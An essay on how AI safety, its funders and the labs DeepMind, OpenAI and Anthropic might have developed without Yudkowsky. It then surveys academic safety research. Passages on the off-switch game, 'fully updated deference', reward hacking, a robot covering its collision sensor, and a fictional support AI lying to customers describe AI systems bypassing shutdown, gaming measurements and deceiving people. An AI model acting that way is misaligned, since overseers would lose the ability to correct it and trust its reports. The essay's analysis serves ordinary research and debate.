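Surveys that ask AI safety researchers how they got into the field miss the people who considered it and chose other work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has 100 researchers and 60 of them say they came through LessWrong. Perhaps 30 of those 60 would have entered the field within a few years anyway, after reading Bostrom or listening to a worried friend. Perhaps another 15 people considered AI safety but found LessWrong strange and went back to computer vision. Without LessWrong, the field would have lost 30 researchers and gained those 15, for a net loss of 15 rather than 60.

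The survey can also understate the loss. Some of the remaining 40 heard about the danger from a lecturer or a member of a student group who had read Yudkowsky. If 10 of them would never have entered the field otherwise, the net loss rises to 25. The same survey result is therefore compatible with quite different answers, and the field could in principle have been larger without LessWrong.

LessWrong seems unlikely to have put researchers off AI safety before 2014. In 2010, a mathematician who disliked the site could apply to Bostrom's institute but had almost nowhere else to go. It is more plausible that the site put researchers off later, when universities had begun to hire and a researcher's colleagues might judge the whole subject by how odd LessWrong seemed.

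### Thiel and Tallinn

An outsider who examined the Institute's accounts in 2011 found that Peter Thiel and several other large donors had supplied most of its revenue. The table shows some of their gifts beside the later grants from Open Philanthropy. The amounts come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, except for Thiel's $250,000, which staff reported to GiveWell.

| Period | Donor | Gift |
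|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Thiel | Matched other gifts, up to $100,000 |
| Year to February 2011 | Thiel | About $250,000 |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Matched other gifts, up to $125,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million over two years |

Thiel also provided half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*. In winter 2013 he matched every gift to MIRI, and MIRI (2013) promised he would add three dollars for each dollar from people who had never given much before and now gave at least $5,000. His foundation's gifts eventually totaled $1,627,000, and Tallinn's $1,631,447. Open Philanthropy has given almost five times as much as the two combined.

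The small early gifts kept the Institute running. In 2011 it was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel gave between 36% and 50%. Yudkowsky's salary was $80,000. Without Thiel, the Institute would have had to find another large donor or lay off several people.

Thiel may not have been paying for safety. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell watched him speak at the Singularity Summits and concluded that he wanted faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that general AI will be catastrophic by default. Thiel may have supported the Institute because he liked the conference. If so, another futurist could have had his money, but would probably have spent it on something else, such as longevity research or building AI, which Thiel also funded by investing in DeepMind. Yudkowsky's contribution was to spend the money on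 salaries for people who worried about the ambitious technology Thiel wanted to support.

Tallinn's case is simpler, because Yudkowsky's essays persuaded him. In an exchange with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn quoted a Google researcher who had told AI developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. Without the essays, Bostrom might have persuaded Tallinn a few years later, but Tallinn's early gifts and his help in founding two other organisations would have come later or not at all.

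### Karnofsky's refusal

GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, recommended charities that could prove they helped people cheaply. It had no particular reason to study superintelligence, but people repeatedly asked it to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend donating to the institute.

One of Karnofsky's three main objections was that an all-powerful AI would be extraordinarily dangerous even if its designers had tried to make it friendly. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute produced what it considered an airtight proof of safety and 100 of the best-qualified people in the world checked it. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

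Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares many routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. A tool and an agent may do the same calculation to find the action that scores best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it and explains the reasoning. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, he argued, they can build a very intelligent tool without a theory of friendliness.

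He also doubted that AI would jump suddenly from narrow abilities to general ones. He expected lesser systems to transform the world first, which would make the Institute's theories obsolete. He thought the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the danger.

Some of Holden Karnofsky's complaints about the Singularity Institute were about its management, including the theft of $118,803 in 2009, which was 22% of that year's budget. He also complained that few experts had endorsed its claims. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences and enjoyed them, but he compared them to pleasant essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't prove that the author can play.

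The article became the most-upvoted ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*. Yudkowsky's readers were evidently willing to hear that his organisation was ineffective.

Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. In 2012 he advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations. Without Yudkowsky, there would have been no Singularity Institute to put him off, but in 2012 he would have had hardly any other organisation to support.

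### What changed his mind

Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, which gave away money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that his change from sceptic to advocate was a major reason Open Philanthropy took up AI risk. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky has joined Anthropic (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*).

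He explained in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that in 2012 he had assumed every important subject has experts. The experts on AI did not endorse the Institute's arguments, so he thought they probably had good replies that they hadn't bothered to publish. He guessed that the distinction between tools and agents was one of them.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing it. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought its message was very similar to the one MIRI had been arguing without much success, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it got a great deal of favourable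 attention, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky noticed nobody using his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

Progress in AI also weakened his proposal. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Neural networks were very hard to inspect, so a tool might not be able to explain its reasoning the way he had hoped.

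The argument did not persuade Karnofsky when it came from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, but it did when it came from an Oxford professor and other experts took it seriously. Little of the evidence he says persuaded him came from Yudkowsky, though he credited MIRI with becoming better run and was particularly impressed by Carl Shulman's reasoning. Shulman and Michael Vassar had also been among the people who first told him about AI risk, in 2007. They had pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk does more good than anything else, and he associated their circle with Overcoming Bias. Both later worked for the institute, Vassar as its president.

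Karnofsky had therefore known the arguments for seven years when Bostrom's book appeared, and had spent part of 2011 debating them with Tallinn, with Dario Amodei joining their first phone call. He was persuaded mainly by a failed prediction. The book's reception surprised him only because he already had a view about why experts ignored the subject. A funder who first heard of AI risk in 2014 might have taken longer to be persuaded.

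Timing also mattered because Open Philanthropy looked for causes that were both important and neglected. Karnofsky needed to see experts take the danger seriously before he believed in it, but once they did, and Elon Musk had given $10 million, he worried that the cause was no longer neglected enough. He spent much of 2015 deciding that it still was. If famous professors had started the field with plenty of government money, he might have believed in the danger and still funded something else.

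### "Somewhat but not incredibly different"

In a LessWrong thread about Yudkowsky's abilities, a commenter, apparently Buck Shlegeris, guessed that without Yudkowsky the situation around AI safety would be "somewhat but not incredibly different", and probably substantially worse overall. The commenter said Bostrom, Shulman and their friends were already discussing the subject, and expected that Shulman and Karnofsky would still have met and talked about it. In the commenter's view, Christiano would also have come across it, perhaps more slowly, and might have tried harder to write for the public if LessWrong had not existed. The early effective altruists would have been persuaded too, somewhat more slowly. The commenter credits Yudkowsky with noticing early how important AI was, and with good terms and explanations, but thinks other people had already proposed most of the ideas.

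The commenter's argument is weakest on Shulman. In August 2005, two years before he met Karnofsky, Shulman played the guard in one of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, and Yudkowsky persuaded him to let the imaginary AI out. Shulman might have come to the subject through Bostrom instead. But the commenter assumes that without Yudkowsky, Shulman would have had the same interests, knowledge and friends. The rule of minimal change allows that only if he acquired them independently of Yudkowsky.

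Another participant doubted the claim about effective altruism, arguing that the movement took up AI risk largely by historical accident, because LessWrong was one of the three communities it grew out of. This participant thought the early movement could have developed in several very different directions, most of which might not have given AI much attention.

People usually trace effective altruism to LessWrong, GiveWell and a group in Oxford. The Oxford group founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Both GiveWell and Giving What We Can began with global poverty. Karnofsky recalls that LessWrong members rarely discussed charity until mid-2010, when one of them argued there for giving generously and effectively. A contest for the best article on efficient charity followed later that year. The two Oxford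 organisations took on full-time staff in 2012, and the name "effective altruism" became prominent in 2013.

These dates favour the second commenter. LessWrong's members joined the movement while it was forming, before *Superintelligence* and before most people had noticed deep learning. Many of them already believed that AI was the most important problem, so they brought the cause with them. GiveWell, the community with the least connection to LessWrong, was still rejecting the case for the Institute in 2012.

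The first commenter has better evidence from Oxford. Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can and also worked at Bostrom's institute, so effective altruists had a colleague who knew Bostrom's case for preventing extinction. They also took up farm animal welfare and pandemics, which shows they would consider unusual causes without Yudkowsky's encouragement. They would probably have taken up AI as one of several threats to humanity's future, and fewer of them would have thought it the most important.

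Karnofsky's money would probably have come too, since he was interested in the cause and was persuaded mostly by how experts behaved. But if Bostrom's book had appeared several years later, Karnofsky would have changed his mind later too, perhaps in 2018 or 2020. Until then, most people who wanted to work on controlling advanced AI would have had to do so alongside another job, as Christiano was doing in 2014.

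## Would DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic exist, and would AI have advanced more slowly?

Some of the people Yudkowsky brought together wanted to build advanced AI themselves, hoping to do it more safely than anyone else would. They may have made it arrive sooner. Without Yudkowsky, there would have been fewer safety researchers, but they might have had more time to work before advanced AI arrived.

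### DeepMind and the chessboard

In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, was looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can. According to millicosm, in *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction, and describes a party Hassabis attended at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Thiel and his firm soon invested about $2.25 million, which made him DeepMind's first major investor.

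Neither Hassabis nor Legg needed Yudkowsky to make him want to build human-level AI. Hassabis told the Times that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting with Thiel, and had planned to use chess to get his attention. He clearly had his ambition, and had chosen his investor, well before the party. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind, describes him as a chess prodigy at five who turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18. Legg had expected human-level AI since reading Kurzweil in about 2001.

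It is harder to say whether DeepMind would still have found funding, because it did not plan to sell anything for years. Neuron Makers, an unsigned history, calls the company close to unfundable by investors' usual standards. It names the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing as another early backer, but he might not have invested without Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, who also invested early, became interested in AI because of Yudkowsky's essays. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because backing it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he would not invest more, because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

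DeepMind needed an investor with Thiel's tastes in 2010, but would have needed one much less two years later. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students built a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy, and then auctioned their services. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because he wanted to work for Google. Nothing suggests that Yudkowsky contributed to the big companies' enthusiasm.

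If Hassabis had failed to raise money in 2010, he could probably have raised it by 2013 or taken his team straight to Google. Yudkowsky's introduction may therefore have saved DeepMind about three years. It may also have given the founders more bargaining power, because they had a working laboratory to sell. They insisted that any buyer keep their technology out of military use and let an independent board oversee their AGI. Facebook offered more money but refused these conditions, so the founders sold to Google for $650 million.

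### OpenAI and an insult

Elon Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in December 2015. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", he testified in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Page, a co-founder of Google, meant that Musk was prejudiced in favour of humans over digital minds. The two had argued about this at Musk's birthday party in July 2015.

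But Altman had already emailed Musk on 25 May, in a message published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world.

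The quarrel may have made Musk more determined, but it cannot have given Altman the idea. Musk also had an interest in how the court saw the founding, because he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports that he told the jury he had come up with the idea and the name. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026, but its verdict does not settle who thought of OpenAI.

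Musk feared Google largely because of DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, he told Hassabis over lunch in about 2012 that he planned to colonise Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind. He tried to buy the company in early 2014, but Google bought it instead. In an email quoted by The Decoder, sent two months after he founded OpenAI, he still complained that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress".

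OpenAI therefore depended on DeepMind's existence, and so indirectly on whatever helped DeepMind. It also depended on the argument for AI safety, which Musk and Altman had both read in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Ambitious engineers might well have started a rival to Google without reading Bostrom, but they would have had less reason to make it a non-profit.

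Effective altruists did not pay for OpenAI's founding. OpenAI was already more than a year old in 2017, when Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million over three years and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI (2024) reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was probably a little over a fifth of the total. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

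### "More to accelerate AGI than anyone else"

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anybody took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky had been criticising Altman's work, and the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) interpreted the tweet as retaliation. Altman had a motive to exaggerate, because these claims were likely to annoy Yudkowsky a great deal.

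The claim about DeepMind is well supported, since other accounts describe the same introduction. The claim about OpenAI rests mostly on Altman's word. He was there, so he is a good witness, but in his email of May 2015 he gave Google as the reason for acting and didn't mention Yudkowsky. Altman may have meant that Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him years earlier that AGI was possible and important. However, according to an attendee's notes in VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman’s talk in London*, he told the audience in May 2023 that he had got involved because AI was "the obvious next thing", which suggests he might not have needed Yudkowsky to point it out.

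Journalists have often repeated the tweet. Alton's *The end is nigh*, in the Spectator, for example, cites it as a sign of Yudkowsky's influence. These repetitions add no evidence, because they all rely on one man's tweet. Hinton and his students have a much stronger claim to having done more than anyone else, since their results started the bidding for AI researchers.

### Anthropic's founders and their backers

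Anthropic's connection to effective altruism is much closer. Amodei, who had ties to the movement, led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. He thought the deal with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers unsuccessfully asked the board to remove Altman, then left. About 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021.

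Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested. The next year, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, provided most of a $580 million round. Bankman-Fried was then one of effective altruism's largest donors and was later convicted of fraud. Amazon and Google did not agree to invest billions until 2023.

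Anthropic's founders didn't need effective altruism to make them ambitious, since they had already built GPT-3, then the most capable language model in the world. They could also have found other money by 2021. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, joined the first round, and a team with that record would have interested many investors. But they left a successful laboratory to start another because of their concern about safety, and without it most of them might have stayed.

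Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so Anthropic also depended on OpenAI existing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind had a 0.7 chance of existing without Yudkowsky, and that OpenAI had a 0.6 chance if DeepMind existed and a 0.3 chance if it didn't. OpenAI's overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.51. If Anthropic had a 0.5 chance once OpenAI existed, its overall chance is only about 0.26. It is much more likely that some similar laboratory would have existed, with other founders and another name.

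In The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk says that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, accelerated the AI race he had hoped to slow down.

### What the safety researchers built

Richard Ngo argues that people hired to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful. He includes himself in the criticism, having joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes how researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic justified building more capable systems as a contribution to alignment.

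At OpenAI, Amodei wanted larger language models partly because people could then give them feedback and discuss human values with them. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Other safety researchers applied RLHF to language models. Several then joined WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

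DeepMind's leaders thought an AI would need some kind of body, at least in a simulated world, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. Then Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, joined DeepMind and argued that language already contains what people have learned from having bodies. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, a method Hassabis had expected to fail because it seemed too easy.

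Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as "a laboratory for alignment". Ngo objects that Anthropic was building this assistant, the predecessor of Claude, to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing assistant safer.

The papers and their authors are on record, but much of what Ngo writes about motives comes from memory and private conversations. He also accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as they grow, but retracted this after seeing further evidence.

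Christiano disputes the importance of RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies that the judges in OpenAI's 2022 tests preferred the small RLHF model even to a far larger one trained by imitation. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, points out that the small model had been trained to please those particular judges, so the test probably exaggerates its advantage. The underlying disagreement is about whether the public would have accepted a clumsier chatbot. Many people might have, since they had nothing better to compare it with.

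Christiano also argued that holding back would only have postponed the danger. If companies neglect an easy way to improve AI, they can adopt it suddenly later, when their computers are more powerful. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. On this view, steady early progress leaves less room for a sudden jump. Ngo answers that the argument works only if something else holds progress back later. He says safety researchers have left very little that could, because they have used the argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public interest all at once.

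Another participant in the discussion pointed out that researchers get no credit for holding back ideas. In early 2023 his research group in Prague realised that language models would do better with space to write down their thoughts, as people do with pen and paper, but the group published nothing about it. Any count of safety researchers' contributions to AI leaves out ideas they withheld, so Ngo's history may overstate their net effect.

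To blame Yudkowsky for this acceleration, we would also have to show that he brought these researchers into the field and that nobody else would have done their work. He probably brought in Christiano, at least several years early. But Ngo credits the first GPT mainly to Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, neither of whom was then known for work on safety. Ngo also rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, because computing power kept getting cheaper for everyone.

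### Three years behind, or six months?

In October 2025 a LessWrong writer imagined a quieter history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton and Russell never worry about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google researchers still invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, because they want better machine translation. Cloud companies then sell language models as dull office software. In this version of 2025, a telephone company's AI, rewarded for closing complaints quickly, tells customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologises and buys better monitoring software.

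In this story, companies first train a model as large as GPT-4 in 2026, three years after OpenAI released the real one. Chips have improved by then, so training it costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. Once companies notice that larger models keep getting better, they invest billions. By 2028 AI is nearly as advanced as a fast forecast for our own world predicts, and hardly anyone has worked on safety. The writer admits that the story is fiction, not evidence. He wrote it to challenge the assumption that a world without the early advocates would have had more time to prepare.

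A commenter replied that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much more like ours, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind. The two disagree on several points:

| Question | The quiet history | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Why did people want to build general AI? | Early advocates had made them take it seriously | Chess computers, science fiction, Kurzweil and cheaper chips had already interested them |
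| Who would have scaled up language models? | Cloud companies, for routine office work | Other ambitious people, in much the same way |
| When? | About three years late | Six months to a year late |
| How much would people have worried? | Hardly at all until about 2028 | Less than they do now |

The writer answered that useful technologies can go undeveloped for a long time until somebody pushes them, and gave the example of solar power, which he said companies had neglected for decades. The history of language models offers some evidence for this. DeepMind was the most ambitious laboratory in the world and still missed their importance, and Altman told his London audience that even OpenAI had not been thinking about them in 2018. Another participant suggested that Replika, a company that sells artificial companions, could have scaled up language models instead. The writer replied that Replika's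 early chatbots scaled badly, and that the company soon moved to a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2.

But other companies were close behind. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Nvidia had a language model with 8.3 billion by August, Google had one with 11 billion by October, and Microsoft had one with 17 billion by February 2020. GPT-3 was about ten times larger than Microsoft's model. OpenAI's rivals were already able to build large language models, though GPT-2 may have prompted them to do it.

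Without any of the early companies, I think AI would more likely have been delayed by one to three years than by six months, mainly because somebody had to spend heavily on GPT-3 before its value was obvious. If only Yudkowsky had been missing, Bostrom would still have been there, and DeepMind would probably have been founded a few years later. The delay might then have been a year or less.

The quiet history also depends on AI catching up after a late start. Suppose that chips halve in price every two years, and that companies raise their spending on the largest model from $1 million to $1 billion over three years, then hold it there. If they start in 2020, they have 2,828 times as much computing power in 2023 as they began with, and 11,314 times as much in 2027. If they start in 2024, they still reach 11,314 times the 2020 level in 2027. The final fourfold increase takes four years with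 the early start and about six months with the late one, so a late start gives researchers far less time to study each new generation of models.

The late starters catch up only because the early ones stopped raising their spending. If the early ones had continued, they would still have been ahead in 2027. So far companies have shown little sign of stopping. Ngo quotes an estimate that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. A late start would therefore probably have delayed powerful AI, though not by the full length of the late start.

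Such a delay would have helped only if people used the time. Suppose that, without Yudkowsky, powerful AI came two years later but an organised safety field came eight years later. Researchers would then have had six fewer years to prepare.

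## What would a field begun by academics or engineers have studied?

How much a late start would have mattered depends partly on what researchers would have studied once they began. Universities and engineering teams have chosen their own safety problems for decades, so we can see what academics and engineers like to study. Many of them could have read Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so the evidence is imperfect, but we can check what each programme was for and whose work it used.

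### Assistance games

Stuart Russell's best-known proposal is the assistance game, which he and three Berkeley colleagues defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016). A human and a robot play the game and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. It should learn what the human wants without coming to want it for itself, so a robot that sees people reach for coffee every morning should make them coffee.

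In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple is worth 0.51, so she slightly prefers staples. She makes two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she strongly prefers them and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. People who know that a robot is learning from them should therefore sometimes teach it instead of doing the task as well as they can, and robots should expect this.

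Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from Wiener's 1960 warning and cite Bostrom, but nothing by Yudkowsky or MIRI. Alan Fern and three co-authors had published a similar model in 2014 with the aim of improving digital assistants. Something like the assistance game would very probably have appeared without Yudkowsky.

The same Berkeley group then asked when a robot would let someone switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch.

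Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and she presses the switch only when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7. The robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone, even without an instinct for obedience, because its goal is to do what is good for her and her decision is evidence about what that is.

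If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10, or 7 − 10e, which is less than the 4 expected from acting at once when e exceeds 0.3. A robot that is 98% sure of its plan expects 9.6 from acting at once and 9.8 − 10e from waiting, so it will bypass her if she is wrong more than 2% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal in size, the robot defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself.

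Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the plan as the plan gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure and she judges plans well. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is sure of its task and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

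People close to MIRI object that the robot's uncertainty runs out. Once it has learned all it can about its owner's wishes, it gains nothing by deferring to the owner, and if it began with wrong assumptions, it will be confidently wrong. They call this "the problem of fully updated deference". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted a related weakness in their game, where the robot can learn about the plan only from the human's decision. With other sources of information, it might disable the switch, study the question and then decide for itself.

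This part of Russell's programme is less independent of Yudkowsky than the part about office supplies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their model similar in spirit to MIRI's earlier work on shutdown. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and it grew out of a workshop in MIRI's network. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) continues the exchange by citing the objection about deference.

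Assistance games have been slow to become practical. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report that earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals. They built a version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 houses. A standard learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their method predicts the person's next actions separately from choosing the assistant's. With help from an assistant trained this way, a simulated builder took 158 actions instead of 200 and finished 80% of the house instead of 71%. The assistant also made real players more efficient.

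The mathematics is still hard. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot can't compute the full solution while it is working, except in special cases. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that guarantee about 63% of the best possible result over time, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee more if a widely held belief in computer science is true.

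### Proofs and limits

Formal verification, an older academic approach, involves writing down what a program must do and then proving mathematically that it will. Researchers have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. In general, such a proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

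A system proven to meet requirement ψ under assumption φ can still do harm if φ is false or if ψ isn't what people wanted. A badly chosen ψ leads to reward hacking, as with the dust-collecting robot. Nobody can prove that a requirement captures what "beneficial" means, because the word has no formal definition. Learning systems are harder to verify because their behaviour depends on data that the programmer hasn't seen.

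Safe reinforcement learning usually promises less than proof. An ordinary learning system maximises its expected total reward. A common safe version also counts a cost at each step, and keeps the expected total below a limit d:

maximise E[Σ reward], subject to E[Σ cost] ≤ d

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for going through a crowd, with a 2% chance of a collision, or 6 for going round it, with a 0.1% chance. If its collision risk can average at most 0.5% per trip, it does best by going through the crowd on about 21% of trips. On average, it then gets a reward of 6.84 per trip and hits somebody once in 200 trips. The limit allows rare collisions, at a rate that somebody had to choose.

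This works well for a machine that can't interfere with the measurement. But a robot able to cover its collision sensor could drive through the crowd every time and record no collisions. Engineers who had never heard of superintelligence would have had little reason to worry about that, and the method would still have helped them build cars, aircraft and factory robots that don't hurt people. Both approaches would have flourished without Yudkowsky, since their mathematics came from software engineering and control theory.

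### Machine ethics

Philosophers worked on a different problem, which was how to build computers that take moral considerations into account. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen addressed it in *Moral Machines* (2008), where they had in mind machines that already act without a person approving each decision. They compared a top-down approach, in which programmers start from an ethical theory such as utilitarianism or a list of duties, with a bottom-up approach, in which a machine learns acceptable behaviour from experience, much as a child does. They expected a good machine to need both.

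The top-down approach quickly comes to require a lot of computation. If a car considers 10 manoeuvres at each of 8 moments, it has 100 million sequences to compare, even before predicting who might get hurt in each. Russell and colleagues note Wallach and Allen's argument that a machine may have to use a faster approximation when a standard is too slow to guide it in an emergency.

A field that began with machine ethics would have paid close attention to cars, weapons and robots that care for the elderly. It would also have asked early whose morality a machine should follow, which Yudkowsky took up only in 2004. But it would mostly have taken for granted that a machine given a moral standard will act on it. Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could write out human preferences this way for a machine that acts across many domains. Their example was turning an entire body of law into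 a formula. Judges apply laws flexibly because they already share the values behind them, but a machine might not share those values.

### What MIRI chose

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's 2014 research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein discuss "Research that Cannot be Delegated" and say they want topics that are "Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused". So MIRI's list differs from the academic one partly because MIRI was avoiding subjects that academics already studied. If Russell had never worked on learning people's preferences, MIRI might have spent more time on it.

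Decision theory was one of the subjects MIRI chose to study. Suppose two copies of a program each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. According to the usual argument, each copy should refuse, because refusing earns 1 more whatever the other does. Both then get 1. But identical programs with identical inputs must make the same choice, so either both get 2 or both get 1. MIRI wanted a theory that handles such cases because people can copy an AI or read its code, and an AI that reasons badly about these situations might behave unpredictably or be easy to exploit.

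Philosophers had argued about similar puzzles since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz published a theory of programs that read each other's code. Without MIRI, much of this work would still have existed as philosophy and economics, but hardly anybody would have considered it a way to make AI safe.

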